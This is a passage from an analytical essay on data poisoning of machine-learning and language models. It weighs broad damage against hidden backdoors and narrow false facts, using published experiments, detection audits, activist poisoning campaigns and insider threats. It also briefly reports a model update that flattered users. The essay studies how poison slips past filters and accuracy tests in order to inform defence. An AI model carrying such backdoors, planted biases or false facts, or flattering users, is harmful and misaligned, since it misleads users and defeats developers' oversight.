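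The poison rates were 2%, 5% and 10%, or between 266 and 1,000 examples. These rates are far higher than an outsider could reach in a web-scale corpus, but that is less of an obstacle here because the attacker writes the whole dataset. On the tweets, 100 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate of at least 99% when the attacker supplied the training data. When the poison came only through the benchmark, the success rate stayed below 8% even at twice that poison rate.

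Two common filters missed nearly all the poison. One removes training inputs with high perplexity, and the other examples on which the model has a high loss. The poisoned examples tended to score lower than clean ones on both measures. With thresholds that flagged at most 5% of clean examples, the perplexity filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned MMLU questions and none of the poison in the other two tasks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering out unusually low values might work better.

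The attack was much weaker when the developer trained the model on preferences, showing it pairs of answers and which one was better. Its success rate reached 30% on one model and 7% on another, even though the second model gained 18 points on its benchmark. The study ran each configuration only once, so the effect of the random seed is unknown. It also did not test whether developers would adopt such a dataset. A company might reject a dataset from an unknown publisher however much it improved test scores, while a student or a small firm might be less careful.

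Benchmarks can influence a system even when nobody retrains the model. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studied coding agents that rewrite their own instructions and surrounding software to score better on benchmarks. Poisoned benchmarks led such agents to adopt changes that made them write vulnerable code. The contamination could persist through later rounds of self-improvement unless the defender already understood the poison well.

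## Narrow errors and shifted behaviour without a trigger

A backdoor escapes a held-out test because almost no test item contains the trigger. An attacker can get some of the same protection without a trigger by damaging the model's performance on a kind of input that is rare in the test, such as questions about one drug or programs in one little-used language. Victims then encounter the errors through ordinary use, but a tester or anyone else could also find them by accident.

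### From a single input to every input

Suppose a slice, meaning any subgroup of inputs, makes up a share s of the test. If poison lowers accuracy on that slice by d and changes nothing else, then

fall in total accuracy = s · d

The attack is indiscriminate when s is 1. If the slice is one image in a test set of 10,000, misclassifying it lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Broad and targeted damage therefore lie on one scale, and an attacker can choose any point on it.

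For example, if accuracy falls from 95% to 40% on a slice that makes up 1% of the test, the total falls by

0.01 × 55 = 0.55 percentage points

The slice makes up 100 of the 10,000 test items, and the model now gets about 40 of them right instead of 95, which lowers overall accuracy by about 0.55 points. With separate tests for the two models, the smallest drop a developer can reliably detect is about 0.9 points, so this one would probably go unnoticed. The slice would have to make up about 1.6% of the test for the same loss of accuracy on it to be detectable in the overall score. Anyone who scores the 100 items separately would see the damage, because chance variation in that comparison is only about 5 points and the drop is about 55.

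A developer who has a clean model can also detect a smaller drop in total accuracy by giving both models the same questions. If their results differ on 5% of the questions, the detection threshold falls to about 0.6 points. At 2%, it falls to 0.4, which is low enough to catch this attack, though the developer would still not know which inputs caused the drop.

The formula uses the slice's share of the test, which can differ greatly from its share of real use. A disease that appears in one benchmark question in a thousand might come up in a third of the questions at a specialist clinic.

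### Poisoning one group of inputs

The 2008 focused attack on a spam filter targeted a single future email. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) targeted whole groups of inputs and measured the damage inside and outside each group. The attacker in this paper cannot see the victim's training data or parameters, but has a separate sample of similar data and, in most of the experiments, knows the network's design.

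The attacker first chooses a group. If the data come with annotations such as age or race, the group can be everyone with a certain combination of them. Otherwise the attacker trains a network on the sample, records how its last layer represents each example, and uses those representations to cluster the examples into 100 groups. The attacker then copies examples from one group, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data.

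The table covers three large networks that Jagielski and colleagues fine-tuned on poisoned data. In each case, the attacker added as many poisoned examples as there were clean ones in the targeted group. The figures are averages over the five most affected groups.

| Task | Poisoned examples | Clean training examples | Points lost inside the group | Points lost outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects (CIFAR-10) | 181 | 25,000 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
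| Judging gender from faces (UTKFace) | 38 | 7,000 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) | 136 | 12,500 | 12.9 | 0.5 |

Jagielski and colleagues describe the attacks as extremely stealthy. The losses outside the group do look small, but they apply to about 99% of the test. On CIFAR-10 the group makes up about 0.7% of the data, so the fall in total accuracy is roughly

0.007 × 61.6 + 0.993 × 1.3 ≈ 0.4 + 1.3 = 1.7 points

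That network's clean accuracy was 86%, so the smallest detectable drop on 10,000 test images is about 1.4 points. A developer with a clean network for comparison might well notice the attack, and three quarters of the evidence would come from pictures the attacker never meant to affect. By the same calculation, the face classifier lost about 3.1 points in total, three times the smallest drop detectable with its 6,054 test images. Only the attack on film reviews, with a drop of about 0.7 points, was at the limit of detection.

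So the attacker has to choose a small group to target and also limit the spillover outside it. Some of the measured spillover may be random variation in training, though. A smaller network for film reviews did slightly better outside the poisoned group when trained with poison than without it.

These are also the most vulnerable groups, and an attacker who wants to harm a particular group may do less damage. In census data on income, for instance, accuracy for Black women who had graduated from high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the attacker used twice as many poisoned examples as the group had clean ones. Knowing the network's design also mattered. When the attacker used a different kind of network to find the CIFAR-10 groups, accuracy fell by only about 16 points.

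Defences that discard suspicious training examples gave uneven protection. On one group of faces, a method called TRIM eliminated a 48-point loss, but on another it made a 24-point loss slightly larger.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove a result about how much poison such attacks need, assuming a model whose output for each group depends only on the training examples from that group. If n examples fall into k groups, at least one group has no more than n/k of them, and that many poisoned examples are enough to change what the model learns more often than not. An attacker therefore needs a smaller share of poison when the data is more varied. Real networks don't fit the assumption exactly, because training on one group also affects their output for others. No group in the experiments fell to zero accuracy, even with two poisoned examples for every clean one. Still, the result agrees with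 the regression that Halder and colleagues solved, in which a few poisoned examples could outweigh the clean ones wherever clean data was scarce.

### Attacks on a single image

Much of the early research on poisoning deep networks studied the narrowest attacks, in which the attacker wants one chosen picture misclassified. In a method called feature collision, the attacker might alter pictures of frogs until a network represents them almost exactly as it represents one particular picture of an aeroplane. The altered pictures are still correctly labelled as frogs. A network that trains on them may then classify the aeroplane as a frog, while its overall accuracy hardly changes.

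These attacks proved fragile. In *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2020) reproduced feature collision under conditions close to the original ones and got a success rate of 92%. The rate fell to 51% when they prepared the victim's network with common training methods, such as randomly cropping and flipping the pictures, and to 4% when the victim was a ResNet-18. Mirroring the target picture cut the rate to 7%, a serious problem for anyone trying to hide a physical object such as a car, which cameras see from changing angles.

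Schwarzschild and colleagues then compared attacks under the same conditions, training networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, or about 1% of the data. Three of the four methods for changing a network's answer on a single image succeeded in less than 3% of trials, and the fourth, Witches' Brew, succeeded in 26%. These results count against the argument's fourth premise, that a hidden change needs less poison than broad damage, when the change is as narrow as one image. Gradient cancelling lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 13.73 points with a poison budget of 3%, while the single-image attacks usually failed with about a third of that budget.

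Choosing similar targets helps the attacker. When Jagielski and colleagues used Witches' Brew against sets of 30 pictures, it changed the model's answer for 13.4% of targets from the same cluster, compared with 7.2% of targets picked at random from one class.

### False medical facts

The harm from poisoning a language model may be a wrong fact, a slanted answer or a recommendation, and general benchmarks often have no question that would reveal it.

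Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University tested the effect of training models on false medical facts in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). According to the technology site TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications that appeared more than 14 million times in the Pile, a public training corpus. They used GPT-3.5 to write convincing misinformation, then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with it. Models trained on the altered corpus gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

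The team then reduced the poison to 0.001% of the training data, and more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. A clean model also makes medical mistakes, so the increase is a better measure of the damage. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, reports a 4.8% rise in harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them. The effect on everyday questions may have been smaller.

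The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the lead researcher works, calls this unexpected. The slice formula makes it less surprising, because a general medical exam may contain few questions on any one topic. But the poisoning also affected answers on other medical subjects, which is harder to reconcile with the unchanged scores and suggests that the benchmarks measured harmful answers poorly even on subjects they covered.

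The team did detect the harm with a program it built to pick out medical claims in a model's answers and check them against a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. The program caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

The researchers estimate that the same attack on Llama 2 70B, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing less than $100 in total to generate. That is 20 million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus, so they are assuming that an attacker must poison the same share of a larger corpus. Planting a false fact may well take more than the 250 documents that planted a simple backdoor, because a false claim about a common drug competes with every accurate page about that drug, and a larger corpus has more of those pages. The facts that take the least poison to falsify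 are probably those that few pages discuss.

The false facts may be hard to remove afterwards. Alber and colleagues tried to repair the poisoned models with changes to the prompt and with further fine-tuning, and neither worked well. Han, Nebelung and colleagues had earlier planted false medical facts by editing a model's weights directly, and the model still did well on other biomedical questions (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, 2024). That attack requires access to the weights, but it shows that a model can be wrong about one medical matter without getting worse at the rest.

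### Ten poisoned examples in a thousand

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied the poisoning of fine-tuning data, where an attacker needs far fewer documents. They took 1,000 ordinary examples, 50 from each of 20 tasks, and added 10 poisoned ones from a 21st task, such as writing a poem from a title. Each poisoned answer mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as Guatemala or the year 1997. An attack succeeded on a prompt if the fine-tuned model's answer mentioned the same thing. A stray mention of Guatemala is harmless, but a company could use the same method to get its products mentioned.

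The researchers tried this on 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, mostly by training adapters. For poems, the planted content appeared in 38.8% of answers on average. In the attacker's best configuration, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70%, and one reached 91.5%. The averages for two other writing tasks were 22.0% and 12.3%. Larger models were not clearly safer or more vulnerable.

The design of the poison mattered more than the model:

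- **Repetition.** Mentioning a fixed item five times in each poisoned answer raised the average success rate from 26.0% to 57.7%.
- **Length.** With a single mention, success fell from 33.7% for answers of 100 words to 11.4% for answers of 1,000 words.
- **Type of content.** Some attacks planted a category, such as any year from a certain list, instead of one fixed item. The poisoned examples contained only 7 different years, but the models went on to use 39 on average, so they had learned a general rule. With people's names they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen.

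On tasks outside the target, the planted content appeared in 0.47% of answers on average and never in more than 6.6%. Scores on MMLU and two other general benchmarks changed by 1.0 point on average and by 3.4 at most. These changes were measured against the models before any fine-tuning, so the ordinary examples could have caused them as easily as the poison. A developer who saw a benchmark score change by 3 points after fine-tuning would have no particular reason to suspect an attack.

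Ten examples were enough partly because none of the 20 ordinary tasks overlapped with the target task of writing poems. Everything the models learned about writing poems during fine-tuning therefore came from the attacker. Ten poisoned poems would probably have less effect in a dataset with hundreds of clean ones.

Average success also depended heavily on the training method. It was 43.1% when the researchers trained an adapter and 4.7% when they updated all of a model's parameters. They think adapters concentrate the effect of the poison because they have fewer trainable parameters. But the full training runs also used a learning rate ten times lower, which may account for part of the gap.

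### Do users find it sooner than a backdoor?

If poisoned behaviour needs no trigger, users and testers can encounter it every day, whereas a backdoor triggered by a random string may not appear until the attacker uses that string. This gives an attacker who wants to stay hidden a reason to prefer the backdoor.

The objection is right that people will probably meet the wrong answers, but they may not recognise them as signs of poisoning. If a tester tries 500 ordinary prompts on the model whose accuracy fell from 95% to 40% on 1% of inputs, there is a 94% chance that the poison spoils at least one answer. On average it spoils about three, but the clean model would have got about 25 wrong anyway. The extra errors attract attention only if somebody notices that they concern the same subject.

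How easily users notice poisoning depends on what the attacker planted. They would notice gibberish the first time they saw it. A user who asks which database to install and gets the name of a respectable product has no reason to complain, and only someone who compared many such answers would see the pattern. A backdoor can also be conspicuous to the people it affects. The coding agent that ran an attacker's command whenever it saw one company's file paths would have done so during that company's daily work, where an engineer might spot the command.

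Testers can detect changed behaviour more easily when it needs no trigger. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), direct questions revealed something odd in every evaluation of models with an untriggered bias, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the bias needed a trigger.

A tester still has to think of the right subject. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents an audit for the kind of attack studied in *PoisonForge*. The audit compares a fine-tuned model with the original on 141 tasks and picks the three where the two models' next-token predictions differ most. It then looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers on those tasks and in none of the original's.

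The researchers ran the audit on 108 poisoned versions of a Llama model. In 53 of them, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task, and the audit identified the right task for 45 of those. It identified the right task for only 11 of the 55 weaker attacks. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list of 141 tasks, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean.

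An attacker can therefore make detection harder by choosing a subject that testers overlook, or by accepting a behaviour that appears only sometimes. The audit also relies on repeated wording, so it would probably be worse at detecting a political slant, which a model can express differently in every answer.

### How long a change can last

The best evidence on how quickly people notice changed behaviour comes from accidents in training. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began to withdraw the update three days later. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's offline tests had missed the problem. Some testers felt that the model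 was slightly off, but it did well in trials with users, so the company released it. The behaviour affected a great many conversations and annoyed people, which is about the worst case for an attacker who hopes to stay hidden.

A narrower change, in how often ChatGPT used the word "goblin", lasted longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, which the company measured but did not find alarming. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a bigger increase, and a new investigation traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a training reward had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as common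 per response there as elsewhere, yet OpenAI took months to make the connection, even with a single odd word to search for.

Neither case involved an attacker, and people discovered both because the behaviour was strange enough to talk about. Known cases leave out changes that nobody noticed, so they probably make detection look faster than it is. Users would have much less reason to remark on false medical facts or a mild preference for one supplier.

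*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical attack that goes undetected for much longer. An insider adds 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and a hospital network's radiology system begins to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. The hospitals find out years later, from a study of past cases. The paper gives a plausible reason for the delay, which is that the errors look like health disparities that doctors already know about.

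## Which attackers choose hidden changes, and which still want broad damage

An attacker who wants to influence a released model has good reason to preserve its general accuracy, because developers will rarely notice a well-chosen narrow error. An attacker who wants the model to fail, or wants the developer to discard it, lacks this reason to preserve accuracy. A rough calculation shows how much the choice of attack depends on the motive.

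### A formula for the attacker's choice

expected gain = a · [s · V + (1 − s) · D] − c

Here a is the chance that the poison enters training, and s is the chance that the developer then releases a model with the intended effect. V is the value of that release to the attacker, D is the value of a discarded run to the attacker, and c is the cost of the attack. If broad damage takes a lot of poison, c is higher. If tests reveal the damage and developers act on it, s is lower. The claim is that hidden changes have a higher s and a lower c than broad damage.

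The numbers in this table are invented, and a is 0.5 throughout.

| Attacker's motive | Attack | s | V | D | c | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit the released model | Broad damage | 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 3 | −2.75 |
| Exploit the released model | Backdoor | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Sabotage the developer | Broad damage | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Sabotage the developer | Backdoor | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |

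For the first row, the calculation is 0.5 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0) − 3 = −2.75.

With these numbers, an attacker who wants to exploit the model should choose the backdoor even if one of the premises were false. If tests never caught broad damage (s = 1), the gain from it would be 2, half the gain from the backdoor. If broad damage cost as little as the backdoor but tests usually caught it, the gain would be −0.25.

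The saboteur gains 2 from broad damage because a discarded run is now worth as much to this attacker as a ruined model in use. A backdoor in a released model is worth nothing to the saboteur, since the model works normally for customers without the trigger. Broad damage is the better choice only for an attacker who has little use for a hidden change. An intelligence service that also wants to harm the developer might value a secret way into a rival's model as much as a discarded run. Setting both V and D to 10 for the backdoor gives a gain of 4.5, more than twice the gain from broad damage.

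D can also be negative, for instance if an investigation could get the attacker fired. With D at −5, the first attacker's gain from broad damage falls to about −5.1, while the gain from the backdoor falls only to 3.75, because the backdoor is much less likely to raise an alarm.

The table leaves out broad damage too small for tests to detect. If s is 0.9, V is 2 and c is 1, the gain is −0.1, so the attack is not quite worthwhile. It would be worthwhile for someone who valued a small decline more highly, such as a competitor in a market where buyers choose between models based on half-point differences on a leaderboard.

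### Stronger poison is easier to find

The formula treats s as fixed, but an attacker can raise or lower it by changing the poison. Researchers have measured the trade-off between an attack's strength and its secrecy, mostly by looking for suspicious training examples or inspecting the finished model. Those checks differ from a held-out accuracy test, so the results are better evidence for the general trade-off than for the specific claim about accuracy.

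*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) examines an attack on LASSO, a linear method that selects the most useful features of the data. The attack moves a poisoned example step by step in the direction that does the most damage, and the example tends to end up at the edge of the permitted range, far from any real example. Frederickson and colleagues mixed two such examples with 40 ordinary ones from datasets on spam, credit applications and votes in Congress. Three of the four outlier detectors they tried gave the poisoned examples the highest outlier scores on every dataset.

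They then gave the attacker a new objective:

damage − φ · (how much the example looks like an outlier)

A larger φ makes the attacker more cautious. In a test on artificial data with 50 clean examples, one unconstrained poisoned example lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. When the defender discarded examples too far from their nearest neighbour, the strongest poison that got through lowered accuracy only to about 94%, roughly a quarter of the unfiltered damage. An attacker who slightly exceeded the filter's threshold would achieve nothing, because the defender would remove the example.

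More recent work shows that broad damage can also come from poison that looks ordinary. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan or the price of a house. Their attacker maximises

α · (error on validation data) − (1 − α) · (risk of detection)

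The attacker cares only about damage when α is 1, and mostly about secrecy when it is 0.1. The risk term is smallest for examples about one typical prediction error above or below the clean regression line, where there is also plenty of unpoisoned data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rescale the damage and risk terms because otherwise one can dominate the other, and the poison jumps straight from obvious outliers to harmless points.

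Without a defence, the model's error was higher for larger values of α, as expected. With α at 0.1, most defences made the model worse than no defence. These defences discard or give less weight to examples that fit the model badly, so when the poison fits well, they can remove clean examples instead. Some defences failed even against the attacker who ignored secrecy, once poison exceeded about 15% of the data.

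These attackers wanted to raise prediction error in general, so a hidden method can serve a broad aim. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that someone who has broken into many identical sensors could poison more readings by smaller amounts with little extra effort. A trusted test set should still reveal a large rise in error, but the defender would not be able to find the examples responsible.

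Backdoors involve a similar compromise. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, planted them in image classifiers by stamping a small picture of an apple on some training images and giving those images a false label. Their detector for poisoned models repairs a copy of the model with a small set of trusted images, then searches for a patch that fools the original but not the repaired copy. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the detector always ranks a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one.

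| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10, five poisoned images gave the attacker a fairly reliable backdoor that the detector hardly picked up. On ImageNet, which has 1.23 million training images, every backdoor from this method that was strong enough to be useful was also easy to detect. Clean accuracy would not have revealed the poisoning on either dataset. On CIFAR-10 it was 95.2% with 50 poisoned images and 95.3% with none. On ImageNet it was 70.2% both with 4,000 poisoned images and with none.

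An attacker also has a reason to use more poison than the backdoor needs. Developers sometimes fine-tune a model on trusted data as a precaution, and backdoors planted with more images survived this better. Removing a backdoor planted with 10 images lowered clean accuracy by about 1 point, while removing one planted with 2,000 images lowered it by nearly 2. Lukas and Kerschbaum found no poisoning attack that both survived repair and escaped detection. However, their detector relies on small changes to pixels, so the figures do not apply to language models.

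### What the same budget buys

Backdoors and broad attacks can be compared fairly directly on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Lukas and Kerschbaum needed 20 poisoned images for a backdoor that worked 99% of the time. Gradient cancelling, the strongest broad attack in the earlier comparison, used 1,500 images to lower accuracy by 13.73 points. It also required knowledge of the training data and heavy computation, whereas stamping an apple on a picture to create a backdoor requires neither.

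The pattern is less clear for language models, because different hidden changes need very different amounts of poison. For several experiments already described, the table shows how much poison the same share would amount to in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

| Effect | Share of poison in the experiment | Same share of 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 0.00016% | 16 million tokens |
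| More false medical answers | 0.001% | 100 million tokens |
| An agent that runs a planted command | 0.1% | 10 billion tokens |
| A 0.2% rise in validation loss from random tokens | 5% | 500 billion tokens |

The first row overstates how much text an attacker must plant, since the gibberish backdoor needed a nearly constant number of documents, totaling 420,000 tokens. It is still unknown whether the planted command requires a fixed share of the corpus. If it does, the attacker would have to plant 10 billion tokens, which is a large amount of text. A backdoor needs little planted text only when a small number of documents or a very low poisoning rate is enough.

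The hidden attacks still do better at any given budget. Ten billion random tokens would make up 0.1% of this corpus, and their effect on validation loss would probably be too small to measure. More carefully designed poison might do more harm, but no experiment has shown serious general damage to a language model at such a low rate.

Document length also affects how many pages an attacker must try. The 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor averaged about 1,700 tokens each, while the comments that Graf and colleagues used to estimate access to a corpus were about 50 tokens long. Delivering the same total, about 420,000 tokens, in 50-token comments would take 8,400 successful comments. At a success rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 6.5 million pages instead of 190,000, which an automated campaign might manage. Delivering 100 million tokens the same way would mean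 trying about 1.5 billion pages.

Some ways of poisoning a dataset cost very little. Large image collections often list web addresses instead of storing the pictures, so whoever buys an expired domain can change what later users download. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work estimating that $60 worth of such domains would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned pictures. Lukas and Kerschbaum mention a successful backdoor in a model trained on captioned pictures that took only 400 out of 400 million, so $60 would buy a hundred times as many as that backdoor needed. At the same price per picture, poisoning 3% of the collection would cost $18,000, which many attackers could afford. They would be more likely to run out of suitable domains, because 12 million of the pictures would have to be on sites that were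 for sale.

Getting poison into the corpus does not guarantee a lasting effect. In their experiments on company preferences, Graf and colleagues trained models on web text containing between 0.001% and 0.1% poison, then fine-tuned them on clean chat examples. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the planted bias, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. If that trend continues in commercial models, someone promoting a product through pretraining data would get a much smaller effect than the model's answers before fine-tuning suggest. In the agent experiments, by contrast, clean fine-tuning made the planted command more likely to appear.

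### Campaigns to spoil training data

Some people openly want broad damage. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes a growing movement that hopes to make future models less useful by feeding them false or corrupted material. One of its tools, Poison Fountain, helps website owners give AI crawlers bad data. Its makers say they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because they consider such systems a threat to the human species (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*).

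A website owner who joins the scheme sets the server to recognise AI crawlers and forward their requests to the Poison Fountain feed, which generates new text or code for each request. The random-noise experiments suggest that this kind of poison would do more harm than gibberish, because the errors are in the content and the format looks normal.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the feed in August 2026 and checked 322 of them by hand. They found invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 68% of those. In one program, the code for handling a missing value and the code for handling a present value were swapped. They then ran the feed's code through the filters used to prepare training data for StarCoder2, a family of open models that write code, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95% of unfiltered code from GitHub. The filters check a program's form,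 so they accept code that looks right but does the wrong thing. Six language models were not good at spotting the faults either, and agreed with the human judgments far less than the human annotators agreed with each other.

Much less of this material is known to have reached a training corpus. StarCoder2's training data comes from code repositories, so the poisoned programs would first have to appear there. A tool called Slopinator automatically packages the code and uploads it to GitHub. In the six Common Crawl snapshots from January to June 2026, Zhang and colleagues found 14 documents from the Poison Fountain feed. The one independent site they identified as running the service did not appear in Common Crawl. AI companies also run their own crawlers and do not publish what they collect, so the true number could be much higher.

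Even a few hundred Poison Fountain documents would probably do little, because each contains different mistakes and correct examples of the same programming functions are plentiful. By contrast, the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment all taught the same response to the same trigger. Nobody has published a test of a model trained on Poison Fountain's feed, so there is no evidence yet that it has damaged one.

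Crawler tarpits cause a different kind of disruption. They trap a crawler in an endless set of linked pages to waste its time and bandwidth. Zhang and colleagues built a copy of the Iocaine tarpit and an ordinary site with pages of the same size and the same number of links. Their crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the tarpit, it reached their limit of 1,500 requests with 5,053 addresses still to visit. A tarpit can therefore waste a crawler's time and bandwidth even if the developer later discards every page.

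Tarpit pages can also get through filters. Zhang and colleagues report that adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the survival rate of some tarpit text from 16.4% to 91.9%. They found 495 different documents from one tarpit, Nepenthes, in Common Crawl and one in FineWeb, a widely used training dataset. But Nepenthes produces incoherent text by stringing together words that often follow one another, and the experiments with random tokens suggest that models can tolerate a lot of nonsense.

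The best-known success of the 2026 campaigns was a narrow false claim. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group, spread a hoax that Vice President Vance had died of rabies after infecting President Trump. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the search engine's AI summary presented the deaths as news. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports that the group had 46,000 followers and quotes a post claiming the vice president died at age 205.

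The hoax shows that a few posts can corrupt an AI search summary, but it is weak evidence about training. The posts gave June 2026 as the date of the deaths, and the false summaries appeared the same month. Most likely, the search tool found the posts and passed them to a model that had already finished training. If so, deleting or ignoring the posts would fix the answer without changing the model. A media researcher at Monash University told AdNews that poisoning groups are "pretty effective" at influencing how AI presents a situation. That seems right for search summaries on subjects with little coverage. Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the posts obvious satire.

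Website owners may find Poison Fountain worth joining even if they don't expect a large effect, because they only change a few settings while its developer does most of the work and bears most of the cost. They may also value the protest or amusement itself, which the formula does not count. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer wrote more than half of the posts in the service's Reddit group, so the campaign may depend heavily on one person's persistence.

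### Artists who want their work left out

Artists who alter their pictures before publishing them can benefit even when a developer notices. Glaze makes small changes meant to stop an image generator from learning an artist's style. Nightshade teaches the generator false associations. For example, it might alter pictures of dogs so that a model trained on them draws cats when a user asks for a dog.

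Nightshade is a targeted attack, since each set of altered pictures affects one subject. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 altered pictures corrupted a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator. If thousands of artists each attacked a different subject, the combined effect could be broad, although no single artist would need to alter many pictures. The tool was downloaded 250,000 times within five days of its release, but a download does not show that someone published altered pictures or that a developer trained on them.

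An artist may also be content if the developer throws the pictures away. The formula needs another term for this, with E as the value of keeping the material out of training:

expected gain = a · [s · V + (1 − s) · D] + (1 − a) · E − c

Suppose the artist values exclusion at 2, spends 0.1 on altering a picture, and has a 90% chance that a filter will remove it. The artist's expected gain is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7, even if the picture has no effect on the model when it gets through. Most poisoners want to avoid a filter, but this artist benefits when the filter removes the picture.

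Countermeasures that clean a picture are worse for the artist than filters that remove it from the training data. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which simple processing, such as enlarging the image, weakened the protection. Other research found that adapting the training to the protection also weakened it. In either case, the developer can use the picture, and the artist neither damages the model nor keeps the picture out of training. Users of pro-AI forums have also shared tools for removing the alterations, though Zhang and colleagues found only 14 posts that reported such a tool, removal code or a training test in which the protection failed.

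### Insiders, rivals and states

An employee can avoid most of the obstacles that someone posting on the web faces. Suppose an insider has a 95% chance of getting poison into training and spends only 0.5. If a ruined model and a discarded run are both worth 10 to the insider, the expected gain from broad damage is 9, compared with 2 for the outside saboteur. Someone who can also tamper with the tests could delay detection, which raises D because a run discarded later wastes more money.

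ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of models in a research project. The company denied that the incident had affected its commercial models and called reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance did not mention poisoned data, and a person with access to the machines has quicker ways to ruin a training run. The case is evidence that insiders sabotage training, but not that they do it by data poisoning.

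Insiders who want to exploit a model have an even stronger reason to hide. Lukas and Kerschbaum tested an attacker who controls training and puts a backdoor in a small, random subset of the network's parameters. After repair, the backdoor still worked at least 75% of the time, and the detection score was no higher than 0.66. None of their attacks that only poisoned data matched these results on both measures.

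A company that caused a competitor to discard a training run would mainly gain the chance to release its own model first. It would have to weigh that lead against the legal consequences of discovery. It might also prefer poison that makes the competitor's product recommend the wrong things or fail for particular customers, since the competitor could keep losing business to those faults after release.

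A hostile state might gain more from broad damage if its target is a country that has paid for only one training run, because having to start again could end the project. If the target is a large company with many runs, the state might gain more from a backdoor in a model that government offices or engineers use. An attacker who already has access might do both, hiding a change in the model and planning to disrupt training if anyone finds it.

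The clearest public example of state-aligned content reaching AI systems is propaganda from a pro-Russian network called Pravda. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Several cited the network's articles directly, which suggests that they found them through web search. The result shows people working to spread particular false beliefs, which fits behavioural poisoning much better than an attempt to lower accuracy. As with the rabies hoax, it does not establish that anyone changed a model's parameters.

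### Where weak testing makes broad damage pay

Broad damage becomes more attractive when the developer is unlikely to notice it. If s rises to 0.7 and the cost falls to 0.5, the first attacker's gain from broad damage is 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 = 3, not far below the 4 from a backdoor. Several common training methods come closer to these conditions than a large pretraining run does.

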